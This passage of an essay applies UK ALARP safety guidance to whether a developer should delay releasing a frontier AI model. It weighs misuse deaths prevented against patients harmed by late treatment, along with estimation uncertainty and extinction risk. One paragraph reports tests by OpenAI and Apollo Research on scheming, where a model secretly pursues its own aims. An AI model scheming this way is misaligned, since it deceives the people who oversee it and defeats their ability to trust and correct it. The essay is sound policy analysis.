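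An attack that could kill 10,000 people is a clear case for the higher disproportion factor, even though the risk to each person is low. If the victims could be anyone in the UK, a 1 in 500 chance of the attack gives each person about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of dying in it. That is below the one-in-a-million boundary, where Fingleton reports a factor of 1. But HSE (2025) said in a circular for inspectors, since withdrawn, that the test should cover societal risk (the danger of many deaths in one event) as well as the risk to each individual. UKOPA says that for major pipelines individual risk is rarely an issue on its own, and that societal risk plays the greater role.

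### Lives on both sides

A delay that lowers the chance of 10,000 deaths by one percentage point prevents 100 deaths on average. Suppose the delay also leads to the deaths of 300 patients whom an earlier treatment would have saved. As in the earlier example of 20 patients, the result depends on which side of the comparison those deaths are counted.

If the lost benefits count as a cost, or nobody counts them, the developer must delay the model and 200 more people die as a result. If they count as a risk that the delay creates, the developer may release it.

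The next table adds the developer's £400 million loss and varies the number of patients. At a factor of 10, the 100 prevented deaths set the limit on costs at £2 billion.

| Deaths from late treatment | Counted as a cost | Counted as a risk of the delay | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| 300 | Delay | Release | Delay |
| 900 | Release | Release | Delay |

If deaths from late treatment count as a cost, the developer is excused from delaying the model only if there are more than 800 of them. If they count as a risk, more than 80 are enough, because the delay then prevents fewer than 20 deaths overall. At a factor of 10, preventing those deaths is worth less than the £400 million that the delay costs.

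The 100 prevented deaths are an average, because the delay has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing 10,000 deaths at once and otherwise prevents none. Some regulators give deaths in one large accident more weight than the same number of separate deaths. Koessler and colleagues describe a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. A supporter of delay could apply similar reasoning here, but each death in the attack would have to count more than three times as much as a patient's death for the 100 to outweigh the 300.

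### What UK guidance does with the patients

Under British guidance, any new risks a safety measure creates generally count against its safety benefit. ONR expects companies to consider whether a measure creates different dangers, for example by activating when it should not. UKOPA cites Irish guidance that balances the risk a precaution removes against any risk it creates. HSE makes the same comparison when choosing between possible rules, because banning one solvent, for example, may lead companies to use a more hazardous one. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, which HSE staff helped to write, treats good outcomes as negative risk.

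It is hard to say whether the developer is responsible for the risk of the patients dying. In a circular it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to subtract any risk that a measure transfers to other people, but only to the extent that the duty-holder controls that risk. HSE kept the rule in a replacement, also withdrawn, and gave the example of a company choosing whether to store a substance in drums or in bulk. The company controls both kinds of storage, so it can fairly be held responsible for the dangers of either.

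A developer has much less control over whether a patient receives a new treatment, because researchers must discover it, a company must test it and doctors must prescribe it. ONR excludes risks outside the duty-holder's undertaking. The developer's position resembles that of the railway operator in HSE's example, which need not consider whether higher fares will lead more people to travel by road, partly because it would be unable to judge the effect on overall risk.

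Someone could object that misuse also depends on an outsider's choices, yet nobody would leave it out of the assessment. ONR counts dangers from outside the undertaking if the duty-holder can act to reduce them. Delaying the model reduces the danger of an attack, and releasing it might reduce the danger to patients. On this reading, both effects would count, even though both depend on what other people do.

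HSE's choice of baseline gives a better reason to treat the two groups differently. HSE normally measures risk from the present situation in the duty-holder's undertaking. Before release, patients are already ill without the model, so a delay leaves their risk unchanged, whereas a release adds a danger of misuse. If a hospital already relies on a model and the developer suspends it to repair a safeguard, the suspension exposes patients to a new danger. The developer controls the service directly, so deaths from the suspension should count as a risk that the safety measure creates.

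For an unreleased model, present guidance therefore most likely leaves the 300 lives out of the developer's case and requires a delay that loses 200 more lives than it saves. The guidance gives the least support to counting those lives as a sacrifice, because the duty-holder does not bear the loss. The regulator might still prevent this result when it weighs strategic factors, which for ONR include the wider public interest and the protection of vulnerable groups, but the patients would then depend on whether it used that discretion.

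### Estimating the reduction in probability

The reduction in probability is the weakest input to all these calculations. For a narrow AI system, engineers can estimate something close to it. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* tested a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. The 246 test images included 64 cracked welds, and the model passed 2 of them as sound. The paper turned such counts into probabilities of error, with a margin of uncertainty that shrinks as engineers run more tests.

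Even there, the engineers needed to know how common defects were, as well as the error rates, to choose the cheapest method of inspection. If every defect was a crack, for example, having a person check the welds that the model rated most dangerous was best only when more than 87.2 per cent of welds were sound.

A frontier developer can measure how often a safeguard fails in tests, but it has no such count of the people who will try to cause a disaster. Feakins and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. In tests, a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on what the model can do, who is using it and what else might prevent it.

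Suppose eight weeks of work would cut the share of dangerous requests that get past a safeguard from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If harm falls in proportion, the delay removes three-quarters of the risk. The middle view requires the delay if the chance of an attack without it is above about 0.27 per cent, and the broad view requires it if that chance is above about 2.9 per cent. Testing the safeguard does not show which figure is closer to the actual chance of an attack. The delay would also remove less than three-quarters of the risk if an attacker could keep trying.

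Koessler and colleagues explained in 2024 why the initial chance is so hard to estimate. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers have a limited understanding of how AI systems work or why they fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about likely attackers. The estimate also depends on the period it covers. A 12-month estimate would suit a company's business cycle, but it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

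One remedy they describe is to divide an attack into stages, such as having the idea, acquiring the material and releasing it, and to ask different experts about each. This makes it harder for a company to influence the overall estimate, but the errors in the estimates multiply together. If there are five stages and each estimate is too high by a factor of 2, or each is too low by that factor, the product is wrong by a factor of 32. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a typical error is a factor of about 4.7 (2 to the power √5).

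An estimate that the delay lowers the risk by 0.5 points would then have a typical range of about 0.11 to 2.4 points. At a factor of 10, that range includes the thresholds of both the middle view (0.2) and the broad view (2.2). The estimate is too imprecise to show whether the delay meets either threshold, so settling which losses count would still leave many cases undecided.

### How guidance deals with uncertainty

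The burden of proof settles some of these cases. Under HSE's 2004 draft, an excess smaller than the uncertainty in the figures is not a compelling reason to refuse. At the best estimate of 0.5 points, the developer must sacrifice at most £1 billion. The broad view's £4.4 billion is 4.4 times that limit, so with a typical error of a factor of 4.7, the developer would narrowly fail to prove its case. On the middle view it would fail easily, because £400 million is below the limit even at the best estimate.

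When a case is too uncertain for a useful range, HSE applies the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to avoid preventive action. HSE does this only if there is good reason, from evidence or a plausible account of the cause, to believe that serious harm might occur, and if the likelihood and consequences are too uncertain to assess with confidence. Inspectors then work from credible scenarios. For example, if a chemical might cause cancer, they can assume that it does and require strict controls. UKOPA gives pipeline companies similar advice for precautions whose safety benefit they cannot assess well enough.

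Many forms of AI misuse would meet both conditions. A developer could assume that a capable attacker will try to defeat its safeguard, and delay release until the safeguard withstands a realistic attempt. This assumption gives the developer a clear reason to finish testing the safeguard, but it can't settle whether a further month of delay is worthwhile, because it doesn't show how much risk each month removes. The effects of late treatment are also uncertain, and a regulator that assumed the worst about misuse and the best about the patients would be applying caution only to the people misuse might harm.

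These problems help to explain why HSE and ONR do not accept an ALARP case based on cost-benefit analysis alone. HSE observes that companies often have limited information about how frequent an accident is and how many people it might kill. A sensitivity analysis can vary those figures, but it cannot include a danger that nobody has identified. HSE also warns against relying on past accidents when the sample is small or the technology has changed. Both problems are severe for AI models, since a new model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

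The arithmetic is still useful alongside the reasoned argument that ONR wants, because it shows where people disagree. On the figures above, a developer that takes the middle view and refuses a delay is claiming that the work would remove less than 0.2 points of risk. Outside experts could ask why it believes that.

### Human extinction in the formula

If the possible harm is the death of everyone alive, £2 million for each of 8 billion people gives £16,000 trillion. At a factor of 10, the break-even reductions become extremely small:

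| View | Cost | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | £10 million | 1 in 16 billion |
| Middle | £400 million | 1 in 400 million |
| Broad | £4.4 billion | About 1 in 36 million |

On all three views, the developer would have to delay if doing so measurably reduced the risk. The estimate would also have to be far more precise than current methods allow. Nobody can tell whether eight weeks of testing lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million or 1 in 1 billion, so the developer could defend whatever answer it wanted by choosing the probability.

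The £2 million value was never meant for this either. HSE said in 2001 that a value of £1 million for preventing a death meant that an average person would pay about £10 to lower their own risk by 1 in 100,000. Such values measure what people will pay for small improvements in safety. Multiplying £2 million by the world's population gives well over a hundred times the world's annual output, which nobody could pay.

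The formula becomes even less useful if extinction counts as infinitely bad. It would then require any precaution that lowers the chance of extinction at all, and it could not rank two risky options. A 1 per cent chance of extinction and a 2 per cent chance would have the same infinite expected loss, although the first is safer. If a delay lowered the chance of extinction in one way and raised it in another, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead, the formula would subtract infinity from infinity and give no answer.

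Feakins and colleagues hoped that ALARP would ease this problem, but HSE's framework handles the most extreme dangers partly by excluding them from the comparison. HSE believes society regards some risks as unacceptable, "however small the likelihood", because their consequences are too extreme. It also said it would not license the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, in which a loss of cooling could speed up the nuclear reaction. HSE objected because the design was inherently unsafe, so it did not need to estimate the probability of an accident.

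Read literally, a rule that ignores likelihood would forbid any model with a nonzero chance of causing extinction, and no developer could prove that its model's chance was zero. HSE narrows the rule by requiring evidence or a plausible causal account of the harm. For harms that meet this condition, a regulator would have to choose a maximum probability by judgment and require developers to show that their models were below it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set such limits, because the people at risk are mostly outside the company.
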